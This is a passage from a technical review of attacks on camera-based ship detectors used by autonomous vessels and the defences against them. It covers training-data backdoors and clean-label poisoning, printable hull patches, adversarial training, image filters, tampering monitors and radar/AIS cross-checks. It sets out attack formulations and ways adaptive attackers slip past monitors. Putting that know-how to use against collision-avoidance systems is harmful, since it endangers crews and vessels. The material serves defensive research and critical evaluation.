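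An attacker can also reach the detector through publicly released weights. Walter and colleagues cite research showing that retraining a model doesn't necessarily remove behaviour that an attacker has planted in it. A developer who retrains a tampered YOLO model on pictures of ships might keep the flaw.

The Plymouth team planted a backdoor that ended in a collision. A backdoor makes a detector behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The team added a visual pattern to some of the training images of vessels and relabelled those vessels as a new class, "trigger", so that the detector would no longer report vessels carrying the pattern as vessels. They altered the validation images too, because a developer who checked the detector against clean labels might have noticed the change.

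In this physical test, the poisoned detector controlled the craft and recognised another vessel correctly until a printed copy of the pattern came into view. The detector then misclassified the vessel, and the craft ran into it. The craft was probably Yellow Tin, since the team used it for tests too risky for Bauza and gives steering by a poisoned model as an example of such a test.

The collision is the most direct evidence that an attack on a maritime detector can defeat a working collision-avoidance system. But Walter and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the success rate or the share of training images they altered, and they withheld the supporting data for security reasons. They report that the position of the sun made a difference, and that salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection.

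The result also depended on how the software treated an unfamiliar label. The detector still found an object where the vessel was, but gave it a label that didn't make the craft stop. A rule to stop for every detected object, whatever its label, might have prevented the collision.

The team then trained a separate network to pick out poisoned images. It had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a training set with 100 poisoned images, it would find 71 of them and wrongly flag about 10 clean ones. The network is useful for choosing which images a person should inspect, but the 29 it misses might be enough to keep the backdoor working.

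**Poisoned images with correct labels.** Anyone who looked through the Plymouth training set could have spotted the added pattern and the wrong labels. A clean-label attack avoids both. The attacker starts with a base image, b, of the class they want the detector to report, and a target image, t, of the object they want it to get wrong. They then search for a poisoned image p that minimises

‖F(p) − F(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

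where F stands for the features a network extracts from an image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the target. The second keeps p looking like the base image. Suppose the base is a ferry and the target is a small boat. A person sees a ferry and correctly labels it "ferry", but the network receives features typical of the boat. In training it learns to associate those features with the label "ferry", and it may later apply that label to the boat.

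*Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Lee and Lee, 2023) describes a scenario in which pirates publish a poisoned dataset, a developer trains a collision-avoidance system on it, and the system later mistakes the pirates' boat for a ferry. In tests on video from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, the detector misclassified the vessel in all 168 frames of one video. In another video of 528 frames, it never misclassified the vessel but failed to detect it in two frames.

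Those 168 frames are closer to one successful trial than to 168, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. The table of results also omits a detector trained only on clean images, which might have mislabelled the same vessel. Ferries make up only about 2% of the labelled objects in the dataset, so the detector had few examples from which to learn the difference.

The complete contrast between the two videos fits how the attack works. An attacker tailors the poison to particular pictures of a particular boat, and the scenario requires the pirates to return to a similar place. A different boat, angle or background would produce different features, so the attack might fail.

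The published scenario is also inconsistent. It starts from footage of a ferry and base images of a boat, which should make the detector label the ferry a boat, but the stated outcome is a boat labelled a ferry. It also describes this outcome as a failure to detect the boat, but a mislabelled boat still has a box around it, so a ship that avoids every vessel would still avoid it. Mislabelling matters more for a system that raises an alarm when small craft approach, or one that applies different collision rules to different types of vessel.

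In the scenario, the attacker makes one poisoned image for each frame of the footage. For a 168-frame video, the poisoned images would equal less than 1% of the roughly 20,000 images in the Singapore dataset. Walter and colleagues cite an estimate that a targeted attack requires poisoning under 0.1% of the data, and another study in which poisoning 3% lowered accuracy by 11%. Both figures come from classifiers, which have a simpler task than detectors.

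A second poisoning study, *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025), reports conflicting results. It also poisoned a detector trained on the Singapore images. The method groups similar-looking objects, finds the parts of each image that matter most to the network's decision and changes only those parts. Ingle, Patil and Pawale computed the poison on ResNet50, an image classifier, mixed it with clean images and retrained a YOLOv5 model that started from COCO weights. The attack works only if features computed on ResNet50 resemble those YOLOv5 learns, so it is partly a transfer attack. The paper doesn't give the share of poisoned images.

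The main result is that poisoning reduced accuracy for rafts from 88.6% to 64.3%. However, the paper gives two sets of figures for accuracy after poisoning, and they agree only for rafts.

| Class | Before poisoning | After poisoning, summary table | After poisoning, confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | 88.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Boat | 94.2% | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Kayak | 80.1% | 78.8% | 88.7% |
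| Ferry | 84.6% | 84.9% | 94.9% |

If the second set of figures is right, poisoning made the detector considerably better at recognising kayaks and ferries, which seems unlikely. The share of rafts mislabelled as boats also differs between the text (36.1%) and the confusion matrix (20.7%). The figure in the text is close to the share of rafts with any wrong label (35.7%), so the two may have been mixed up.

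The main result Ingle and colleagues report is rafts labelled as boats, but "raft" isn't among the seven classes in their description of the dataset. The poisoned images were also made from pictures of barges and targeted boats, which should make the detector call boats barges instead. The paper mixes its poisoning results with attacks on test images, which are a different threat. Its accuracies for FGSM on test images match, to two decimal places, the highest values in Lee and Lee's earlier transfer test at all five perturbation budgets, so they may not be an independent measurement.

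Because of these flaws, the study adds little to Lee and Lee's result, and the evidence that clean-label poisoning can work on a maritime detector still comes mainly from one video.

### Painting a surface in view

An attacker can use a patch without access to the ship or its developer, because the ship's camera captures the pattern and passes it to the detector. However, the attacker can't set exact pixel values, which vary with the viewing conditions.

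Researchers deal with this by optimising the patch over many such conditions at once. Walter and colleagues write the problem as a search for the patch P that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(P, x, l, t)) ]

Here A is the image produced by pasting the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Pr is the probability that the detector gives the attacker's desired output ŷ, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. A patch that works perfectly from one angle but fails from all others has a poor average, so the search favours patterns that work moderately well from most angles.

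*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses two further penalty terms to keep the patch practical to make. The first penalises the total distance between the patch's pixel colours and the nearest colours a printer can produce. The second penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera blurs fine detail. Both terms limit the patterns an attacker can use, so a printable patch is usually weaker than an unrestricted one. The paper uses overhead images of ships, which pose a different viewing problem because they show the deck but no horizon or hull side.

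At sea, distance limits a patch more than printing does. With the camera from the earlier calculation, a panel 1 metre wide spans 7.5 pixels at 200 metres, and 2.5 pixels after the software resizes the frame to 640 pixels. At one nautical mile it covers less than one pixel, so its pattern blurs into one average colour. A 10-metre boat seen side-on is already as wide as a grid cell at about 630 metres. The detector may therefore have been detecting the boat for some time before the patch covers enough pixels to interfere. A longer lens or a higher input resolution would extend the range of both the patch and the detector.

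Walter and colleagues consider patches one of the most likely attacks on Bauza, because an attacker can develop one without the detector's weights and then only has to place it where the vessel will pass. Their evidence is slight, since they only pasted a patch, generated by an evolutionary algorithm, digitally onto a picture of a vessel. The detector had reported that vessel with a confidence of 0.57 and stopped reporting it once the patch was there.

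The picture favoured the attacker because rain, waves and difficult light had already lowered the confidence. The logit had to fall by only 1.1 to reach the threshold of 0.3, less than half the fall required in the team's full-image test. The team did not test a printed version of this patch. They say patches transfer strongly between models but give no transfer figures of their own. The physical collision came from a backdoor, so it isn't evidence that a patch would work on a detector nobody had tampered with.

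### A patched hull seen from the shore

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) measures how often a patch on the hull deceives a camera, giving the numbers that the Plymouth patch test lacks. The paper is mainly about checking whether a vessel moves as its label suggests. It considers the defence of a port against hostile uncrewed boats, where a patch can help the attacker by hiding the boat from the detector or by making the detector label it as harmless fishing or recreational traffic.

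Reifschneider trained three detectors, a small and a large YOLO11 and an RT-DETR, on about 23,000 images from four public sources and a small collection of pictures of uncrewed boats. Without a patch, the detectors found 91% to 96% of the uncrewed boats in the shore-view test images. Reifschneider computed the patches using the two YOLO11 models, limiting their colour and smoothness and varying the viewing conditions while computing them. The white-box test applied each patch to the model used to compute it, the grey-box test to the YOLO11 of the other size, and the black-box test to the RT-DETR.

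| Attacker's access | Target | Boats hidden by the patch |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Small YOLO11 | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| White-box | Large YOLO11 | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Grey-box | Small and large YOLO11 | 18% to 29% |
| Black-box | RT-DETR | 5% to 8% |

The sample is very small. With 6 successes in 33 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 34%. The difference between 18% and 23% is only two boats, so we can't tell from the table which YOLO11 is more vulnerable, or whether a white-box attack beats a grey-box one. The results against RT-DETR correspond to two or three boats out of 37. They agree with the transfer experiments on full-image perturbations, where changing the architecture usually weakened the attack.

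Some of the misses may occur simply because the patch covers part of the hull, whatever its pattern. Reifschneider reports no comparison with an ordinary painted square. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison in their overhead images, where patches of random colours succeeded 7% to 11% of the time and computed patches 49% to 58%. If covering part of a hull has a similar effect in views from the shore, it could account for all of RT-DETR's misses and a good part of YOLO11's.

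The test did not count a boat as a success for the patch if simulated glare or spray had already hidden it. Even so, glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points at their most severe, while a rough sea made little difference. This supports the earlier point that bad conditions leave less confidence for an attack to remove. Walter's team found that salt and water drops weakened their backdoor, but their test used a real lens and a printed trigger, while this one added the patch and the weather in software.

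All the patches in Reifschneider's experiment were digital rather than painted on a hull, so the results leave out fading, dirt, waves breaking over the pattern and the curve of a real bow. The same software simulated viewing changes in both the search and the test, which also favours the attacker.

The figures apply only partly to an autonomous ship, because the experiment used a fixed camera on shore and included only boats whose box measured at least 32 pixels on its shorter side. For the ship's camera in the earlier calculation, a boat standing 2 metres above the water reaches that size only within about 94 metres, even in the full frame. At greater distances the patch would cover fewer pixels, but the detector would also detect the boat with less confidence. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

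In 420 attempts, no patch made a detector label a hostile boat as a fishing or recreational one. In most images, the detector still reported an uncrewed boat.

The 420 attempts are not independent. Their number matches four attempts on each of the 33, 35 and 37 boats that the three detectors had found unaided, and the detectors probably saw many of the same pictures. If all the attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. With only 37 independent images, the limit would be about 8%. Reifschneider therefore doesn't claim that such relabelling is impossible at sea.

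The result still differs sharply from that of an earlier study on cars by Shapira and others, which Reifschneider cites. That study used the same kind of loss to make a detector label a car as a bus, and reported success in more than 90% of both digital and physical trials. Reifschneider suggests that the boats' smaller size, the scarcity of training images (only 261 training and test images showed uncrewed boats), the choice of detectors or the viewing conditions may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test these separately.

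For a port's defenders, a false "fishing boat" label is worse than a missed boat, because a missed boat still appears on radar and the mismatch with the detector's output can raise an alarm. An autonomous ship has to keep clear of a boat whatever its label, so missed boats are the more serious error for collision avoidance. In these results, 18% to 29% of boats disappeared and none changed class.

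## Hardening the detector itself

The ship detectors in these attack tests had only ordinary training, which does not protect against adversarial attacks. A developer can train the detector on perturbed images, filter each frame before detection, or add a monitor that rejects suspicious frames. The first option, adversarial training, is the most studied of the three and has produced the largest gains.

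### Training against the worst image

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that search:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with no pixel change larger than ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The labels y stay correct, so the detector learns to report the boat despite the perturbation. The two searches have to alternate because each change to the weights changes which perturbation does the most harm. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a network of this size, so developers approximate it with one or more gradient steps. The strength of this approximate attack limits how robust the detector becomes.

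Zhang and Wang's *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) extended the method from image classifiers to detectors. A detector has several losses, so the developer has to choose which one the inner attack should raise. Zhang and Wang used the box and class losses. Choi and Tian, who had found that attacks on objectness did the most damage to YOLOv4, added the objectness loss. One step of their algorithm works on a batch of eight images:

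1. The detector processes the clean images, and backpropagation finds three gradients for each one, from the objectness, box and class losses.
2. A single FGSM step of 4/255 along each gradient produces three perturbed versions of the image.
3. The detector runs on all three versions, and the algorithm keeps the one with the highest total loss.
4. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the clean image plus the loss on the version it kept.

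An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. A step in Choi and Tian's method takes four forward passes and five backward passes, so it needs between four and five times the computation. They chose FGSM because an inner attack of ten PGD steps on a single loss would need about twelve times the computation of an ordinary step. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the finished detector runs at its usual speed on the ship.

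Adversarial training also makes the ship's detector less accurate on clean images. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey, describes this loss as a central problem of the method. It probably occurs because the network learns to ignore non-robust features, the faint textures that help it tell a hull from water. When a boat is distant, the detector may have little else to go on. One remedy, Det-AdvProp, keeps separate normalisation layers (which rescale the network's features) for clean and perturbed images.

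### Gains on road images

Choi and Tian hardened YOLOv4 in several ways and attacked each version with ten PGD steps on the objectness loss, using a budget of 4/255. The table shows each version's mAP50 under this attack.

| Inner attack used in training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images only) | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Box loss | 37.9% | 33.2% |
| Class loss | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| Total loss | 39.7% | 34.6% |
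| Objectness loss | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Most damaging of the three | 42.3% | 34.8% |

Adversarial training improved on ordinary training by up to 21 points on KITTI and 12.6 on COCO traffic. Much of that improvement comes from adversarial training in general, since even training with the box-loss attack added 9 to 11 points. Training on objectness alone beat training on the total loss by 10 points on KITTI, but on COCO traffic the best objectness-aware version beat it by only 0.2 points. YOLOv8 and later versions have no objectness score, so a developer would have to adapt the method to harden one of them.

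The protection is also far from complete. The ordinary detector scored 80.1% on clean KITTI images, 31 points more than the best hardened version scored under attack. Choi and Tian do not report how the hardened versions performed on clean images, so it is unclear how much hardening reduced accuracy there, if at all. Their attacks were white-box but used the same budget as the training, so a stronger attack might have done more damage.

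### Four attacks under the same conditions

Training on perturbed images requires choosing an attack, and attack papers are hard to compare because they use different images, detectors and definitions of success. Winter and colleagues ran four attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on photographs from PASCAL VOC. EBAD and CAA change objects' labels, *Phantom Sponges* adds false boxes, and OSFD causes errors of any kind. OSFD weakens the network's internal features that matter most for an object and strengthens those around them.

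Papers define the perturbation budget, ε, differently. In EBAD, ε limits the final change to each pixel, but in CAA it limits only the change made at each step. With ε set to 10, CAA's largest pixel change averaged 44. Winter and colleagues therefore also measured LPIPS, which compares the features a separate network extracts from the original and altered images. LPIPS matches human judgement better than pixel differences do. When they inspected the images themselves, they found that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and visible above 0.3.

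OSFD had the smallest maximum pixel change, 7, but its LPIPS reached 0.20, nearly double the 0.11 of EBAD with a budget of 10. Resizing probably explains some of this gap, because the limit of 7 applied to OSFD's resized image, while the researchers measured LPIPS after returning the image to its original size. A typical VOC photograph is 500 × 375 pixels, so changing every color value by 7 would give a Euclidean distance of 5,250. The reported average is 8,256, so resizing must have added further changes.

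The next table shows how much of its clean mAP50 each detector lost under two of the attacks. OSFD used YOLOv3 to compute its perturbations. EBAD, with a budget of 30, used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates and refined its perturbation against YOLOv3.

| Target | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.3% | 74.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.7% | 72.5% |
| DETR | 89.5% | 53.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, transformer backbone | 85.5% | 17.1% |
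| YOLOX | 84.3% | 12.1% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 4.5% |

OSFD transferred far better than the attacks in the maritime experiments. Manasut and colleagues had used TOG fabrication, and Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their benchmark because it transfers so poorly. TOG fabrication cut the mAP50 of the YOLOv3 model it was computed on from 78.7% to 37.1%. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the score fell only from 75.8% to 68.2%, a relative loss of 10%, close to the average of about 11% in the maritime experiment. The weak transfer between ship detectors may therefore be largely due to the choice of attack. Nobody appears to have tried OSFD on ship detectors. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on the benchmark's graphics processor, which is much too slow for live video.

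Only the DINO result supports Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors. DETR also uses a transformer, and Mask R-CNN had a transformer backbone in this test, yet OSFD cut the mAP50 of both by more than 85%. DINO had the largest backbone and the highest score on clean images of the seven detectors, and either could explain its resistance. When the researchers computed OSFD on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone comes from the same family as DINO's, DINO's mAP50 loss rose to 40.2%.

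### Which attacks to train on

Winter and colleagues then trained a COCO-pretrained YOLOv3 for another 50 epochs on attacked VOC images. The table gives the retrained model's mAP50 on clean images and under each attack, with CAA at ε = 30 and EBAD at ε = 50.

| Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | *Phantom Sponges* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
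| CAA | 72.2% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

The mixture in the last row worked best overall. Compared with OSFD alone, it scored 11 points higher under EBAD and half a point lower on clean images. Winter and colleagues attribute this to OSFD disturbing both the location and the class of objects, while EBAD mainly changes the class.

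The mixture lowered YOLOv3's clean score by 2.8 points and Faster R-CNN's by 6.1 points (from 80.4% to 74.3%), so a developer can't assume that the drop will be small for another design.

Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images. When they replaced three quarters of the CAA images with clean ones, the score on clean images rose by 2 points, but the score under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. The case for their recommendation is weaker when training with OSFD images, because a training set with only a quarter OSFD images still gave 64.1% under OSFD and 74.1% on clean images.

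### When the attacker knows about the defence

These scores may be too high, because the attacks in the test may not have been aimed at the hardened detector. Winter and colleagues do not report computing new perturbations against the hardened weights, and two of their results suggest that they reused old ones. First, further training on clean photographs alone raised the score under a weaker version of EBAD (ε = 10) from 22.0% to 48.7%. They attribute this to the closer match between training and test images, but a perturbation tailored to the old weights would also become less effective once the weights changed. Second, the detector trained on EBAD images scored higher under that weaker attack (70.0%) than on clean images (68.7%). A new white-box attack computed against the hardened weights should lower the score.

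An adaptive attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when searching for a perturbation δ. Against a hardened detector, the attacker computes gradients through the new weights. If the ship filters each image with a function F, the attacker maximises L(F(x + δ), y) instead of L(x + δ, y). If a monitor looks for suspicious images, the attacker adds a term that keeps the monitor's score low. A test that omits these steps uses an attack built for a different system, much like a transfer experiment, so it overstates the protection.

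Some defences also hide the gradient without removing the weakness. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress through it. An attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Choi and Tian cite a 2018 paper in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that such "obfuscated gradients" give "a false sense of security".

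A real attacker may know less. Nguyen and colleagues cite a grey-box case in which the attacker knows only the defending network's architecture. A defence that works only in that case depends on keeping the weights secret.

### Patches and pretrained backbones

Training a detector against faint perturbations of the whole image may give it little protection against a painted hull. *PBCAT* (2025) argues that the two threats are too different for one kind of training to cover both, and that training a detector with patches normally takes too much computation. Its method combines patches with small pixel changes and uses gradients to quickly find effective places for the patches.

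*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) gives some idea of how well adversarial training protects YOLOv8 against patches. The paper tested patches on detectors that combine visible and infrared images of vehicles. By its strict measure, the patches succeeded against YOLOv8 78.4% of the time without a defence and 52.1% with adversarial training. The 78.4% matches the paper's result for a patch computed on a different detector, whereas a patch computed on YOLOv8 itself succeeded 88.9% of the time. The attacker in the defence test therefore probably had neither YOLOv8's weights nor any knowledge of the defence, yet about half of the attacks still succeeded against adversarial training.

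Developers could also start from a backbone that someone else has already hardened. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) combined such backbones with brief adversarial training, kept the detectors' design unchanged, and reported much better robustness than earlier methods. This approach would suit maritime developers, who usually start from public weights, although attackers could use the same weights.

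### No test on a ship's own images

No published study appears to have evaluated an adversarially trained YOLO detector on images from a vessel's own camera. Reifschneider's November 2026 study, the newest maritime test of YOLO under attack, focuses on other sensors as protection rather than on hardening the detector.

Results from road scenes and VOC photographs are a poor substitute for results at sea, because few of the objects in them are as small as a distant boat. Nguyen and colleagues list defences for small objects among the gaps in current research. Winter and colleagues leave open whether robustness gained on one set of images holds when the weather, light or sensor changes. It is also unclear how hardening would affect accuracy on clean images at sea. A loss of three points of mAP50 could be spread evenly over all vessels or fall mostly on the smallest, and the average would be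 the same.

Computation need not prevent adversarial training. At 44 seconds per image, making one OSFD version of each of WUTDet's 100,576 images would take 51 days on a single processor of the kind Winter and colleagues used. Training with Choi and Tian's FGSM method would take only four to five times as long as ordinary training.

### Filtering the image before detection

A filter is meant to remove the perturbation while preserving the objects. Computed perturbations often change sharply from one pixel to the next, so compression, smoothing or resizing can weaken them. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, summarise an earlier study in which JPEG compression made two attacks on image classifiers less successful. Winter and colleagues call compression an incomplete defence that needs to be combined with others.

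In their benchmark, an attack called AFOG cut DETR's mAP50 to 13.2% on images at the size the attack had used. When the researchers returned the same images to their original size, the score rose to 66.6%, compared with 80.3% on clean images. But AFOG did not account for this resizing, and an attacker who expects a filter can plan for it. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a maritime case study, cites a 2017 workshop paper on "Jpeg-resistant adversarial images".

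At sea, the filter may also remove the boat. The 10-metre boat at one nautical mile covers about 2.7 by 0.54 pixels in the resized frame. If its hull is 60 steps darker than the water, its middle pixel is only 32 steps darker, because the boat is about half a pixel high. A simple smoothing filter replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block. The boat fills about 1.46 of the nine pixels, so its contrast drops to 60 × 1.46 / 9, or about 10 steps.

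As in the earlier resizing example, averaging nine pixels also reduces independent changes of 8/255 to about 2.7/255. The boat's contrast and the perturbation both shrink by about two thirds, so the filter doesn't help with this boat. Near the middle of a large ship's hull, where all nine pixels are dark, the contrast stays at 60 and the filter helps. A filter may therefore look effective on a test set full of large ships while making the detector worse at finding small craft.

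JPEG compression has a similar weakness. It discards weak, fine detail within each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and this boat is about 8 pixels long and less than 2 high in the full frame, so compression can remove some of the boat along with the perturbation. Tiling the frame and filtering lightly would preserve more of both.

More complex filters use a neural network to rebuild a clean version of the image. Winter and colleagues describe one design that trains an encoder to produce the same internal features for clean and attacked images, and a decoder to rebuild the image from those features. A network trained mainly on images of open water could redraw a faint boat as a wave. In the visible and infrared test of YOLOv8, purifying the input lowered the patches' success rate only from 78.4% to 74.5%.

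### Monitors that look for tampering

A monitor checks whether an image is trustworthy without altering it. *A Robust Defense Mechanism Against Adversarial Attacks in Maritime Autonomous Ship* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) proposes a monitor that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The monitor models the codes of normal images as a mixture of bell curves. An attacked image should have an improbable code or be rebuilt badly, and either can raise an alarm. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, then tunes the decision rule.

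The paper reports an accuracy of 87% on clean data and a "robustness" of 20.5%, which it defines as the share of attacked inputs that the system handles correctly. The system therefore still got about four in five attacked inputs wrong. The four "baseline defenses" in the results (FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) are all attacks, so it is unclear what the defence improved on.

It is also unclear which data produced the results. The paper names the Singapore Maritime Dataset, but its setup describes 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. It reports that, with the defence in place, 94.9% of ferries were labelled correctly and 20.7% of rafts were mislabelled as boats. The group's poisoning study gives the same two figures for a YOLOv5 model without this defence. The attacks used to test the defence came from a standard software library and were not designed to get past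 the autoencoder. The paper therefore provides no usable evidence that the method would protect a ship.

Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, published a more careful experiment in 2026. Their network marks the pixels that belong to ships in satellite images, so it is not a YOLO detector and does not use images taken from the water. They ran it on a small computer built for vehicles and drones and recorded image, model and hardware signals. The image signals included texture, fine detail and the error left by JPEG compression. The model signals included output probabilities and running times, and the hardware signals covered temperature, memory, power and processor load. For each type of attack or distortion, they trained a separate classifier on 14,000 images and tested it on 6,000, half of them altered.

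The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A classifier that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Change to the image | Image signals | Model signals | Hardware signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, about 5/255 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| PGD, about 25/255 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
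| Strong blur | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The hardware result makes sense, because this network, like YOLO, does the same amount of work on every image. The tool also measured the whole computer, including background tasks. On a ship, a large number of false boxes might still show up as extra work for NMS or the tracker, but this experiment didn't include that kind of attack.

The near-perfect image results are less useful than they look. Each classifier was tested on the same attack, at the same strength, that it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would recognise a new attack. The satellite images are also distributed as JPEG files, so an altered image might stand out only because it was changed after compression. The study didn't test attacks designed to deceive the monitor, for instance by keeping the image's texture statistics normal.

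The monitor detected blur almost perfectly, but blur at sea usually comes from spray, fog or the ship's motion, so a monitor that treats every blurred frame as an attack would raise alarms in ordinary bad weather. Even in clear conditions, the FGSM classifier flagged 14 of 3,000 clean images. At one frame per second, that rate would produce about 17 false alarms an hour, and since real attacks are rare, nearly every alarm would be false.

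Another kind of monitor compares the outputs of two networks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) pairs an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object, and treats a mismatch between their outputs as a sign of attack. It tested 30 pairs. A perturbation computed on one network often affected the other too, especially if they had similar backbones, but the monitor works because the two were usually affected differently. An adaptive attacker would compute one perturbation against both networks and try to make their wrong outputs match.

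Researchers have already built an attack of this type, called ADC, against a different check, which looks for objects that don't belong together. Winter and colleagues say it can hide, invent or relabel objects while keeping the scene plausible enough to pass. The check would have few objects to compare at sea anyway, since a frame may contain only one boat.

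## Checking the camera against radar, AIS and motion

One perturbation can fool two networks if both use the same camera image, but radar and AIS don't use that image. A pattern painted on a hull leaves the hull's radar echo almost unchanged, and a perturbation of the video feed doesn't alter the position another vessel broadcasts over AIS. If an attack hides a vessel from the detector, the ship may therefore still have a radar contact or an AIS report for it.

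Whether these checks help depends on how the ship's software combines its sensor data, which is called sensor fusion. Good fusion reveals when the camera disagrees with the other sensors, but if fusion is poor, the software can discard a correct radar contact because of a camera error.

### How a missed detection can cancel a radar contact

Suppose the odds that a vessel occupies a certain area of water are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Radar then reports a contact there. If such a contact is 18 times as likely with a vessel present as without one, its likelihood ratio is 18, and the odds become

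(1/9) × 18 = 2

or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The camera detects nothing in the same area. The software assumes that the detector finds 95% of vessels and correctly reports empty water 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "no detection" is therefore 0.05/0.95, which cuts the odds of a vessel being there to 0.105 and the probability to about 10%, so the radar contact has made almost no difference.

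The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% miss rate holds only if nobody is attacking the camera. If the software uses a 30% miss rate instead, the probability is 39%. For comparison, hull patches hid up to 29% of the boats in Reifschneider's tests.

| Assumed miss rate | Probability of a vessel after radar contact and no camera detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 95% | 67% |

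At a miss rate of 95%, the detector is as likely to report nothing over a vessel as over empty water. Its result therefore provides no information and leaves the radar's estimate at 67%. But a designer who always assumed such a high miss rate would lose the camera's help in rejecting false echoes.

Video makes the problem worse if the software treats each frame as new evidence. Two misses at the 5% rate would cut the probability from 67% to about 0.5%, but a patch stays on the hull from one frame to the next, so the second miss adds little information.

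Something similar has happened on a real vessel without any attack. In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) combined radar with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, on an uncrewed vessel. The radar covered about 1,600 metres and updated 0.8 times a second. The lidar reached at most 80 metres but updated ten times a second, so it made about 12 scans between radar updates.

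The tracker used a 40% detection probability for each sensor, whatever the object's distance. Each scan without a detection therefore multiplied an object's weight by 0.6, and 12 such scans cut it to about 0.2% of its starting value. Boats beyond the lidar's range disappeared from the track list even though the radar could detect them. The combined system scored 42.0 out of 100 for tracking, while radar alone scored 74.3.

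The combined score rose to 81.4 when Larsen and Mathiassen made the assumed detection rate depend on distance and blind sectors, and allowed for more false echoes in some conditions. The experiment used only two recorded sequences, but it shows that adding a sensor can make tracking worse.

The same correction would not protect against an attack and could make one more harmful. The corrected tracker sets the lidar's detection probability at 95% within 50 metres, so each miss there multiplies the weight by 0.05. In a camera model built this way, a missed detection would count most at close range, where the camera can also resolve a hull patch most easily.

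### Fusion networks that depend on the camera

Some systems feed camera and radar data into a single neural network, which learns how to combine them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such networks on road scenes, disturbing one sensor at a time. Two of the networks detected objects and three estimated distance.

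Strong Gaussian blur on the front camera lowered the mAP of both object detectors by about 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. Each detector scored nearly the same under most of the strongest camera disturbances, whatever the type of blur. The cars had six cameras, so the detectors probably lost almost everything in the front view but kept what the other five cameras captured. The front radar was still working but did not make up for the loss.

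Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses an object, the detector also discards that object's radar points. This makes the detector resistant to false radar points but vulnerable to an attack on the camera.

The camera disturbances were blur and lens distortion, not perturbations computed against the networks. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used computed patches, which degraded all six camera–lidar networks tested without altering the lidar data. Both studies used road data, and *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that car radar works very differently from marine radar. The percentages therefore don't carry over to ships, but a maritime network that relied on camera proposals would have the same weakness.

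### Raising an alarm when sensors disagree

A presence check keeps the radar contact and raises an alarm if the camera should also detect the object but does not. The route planner continues to avoid the contact while an operator or another sensor checks it. The camera can still add information about the contact, such as the type of vessel, but a missed detection can't remove it.

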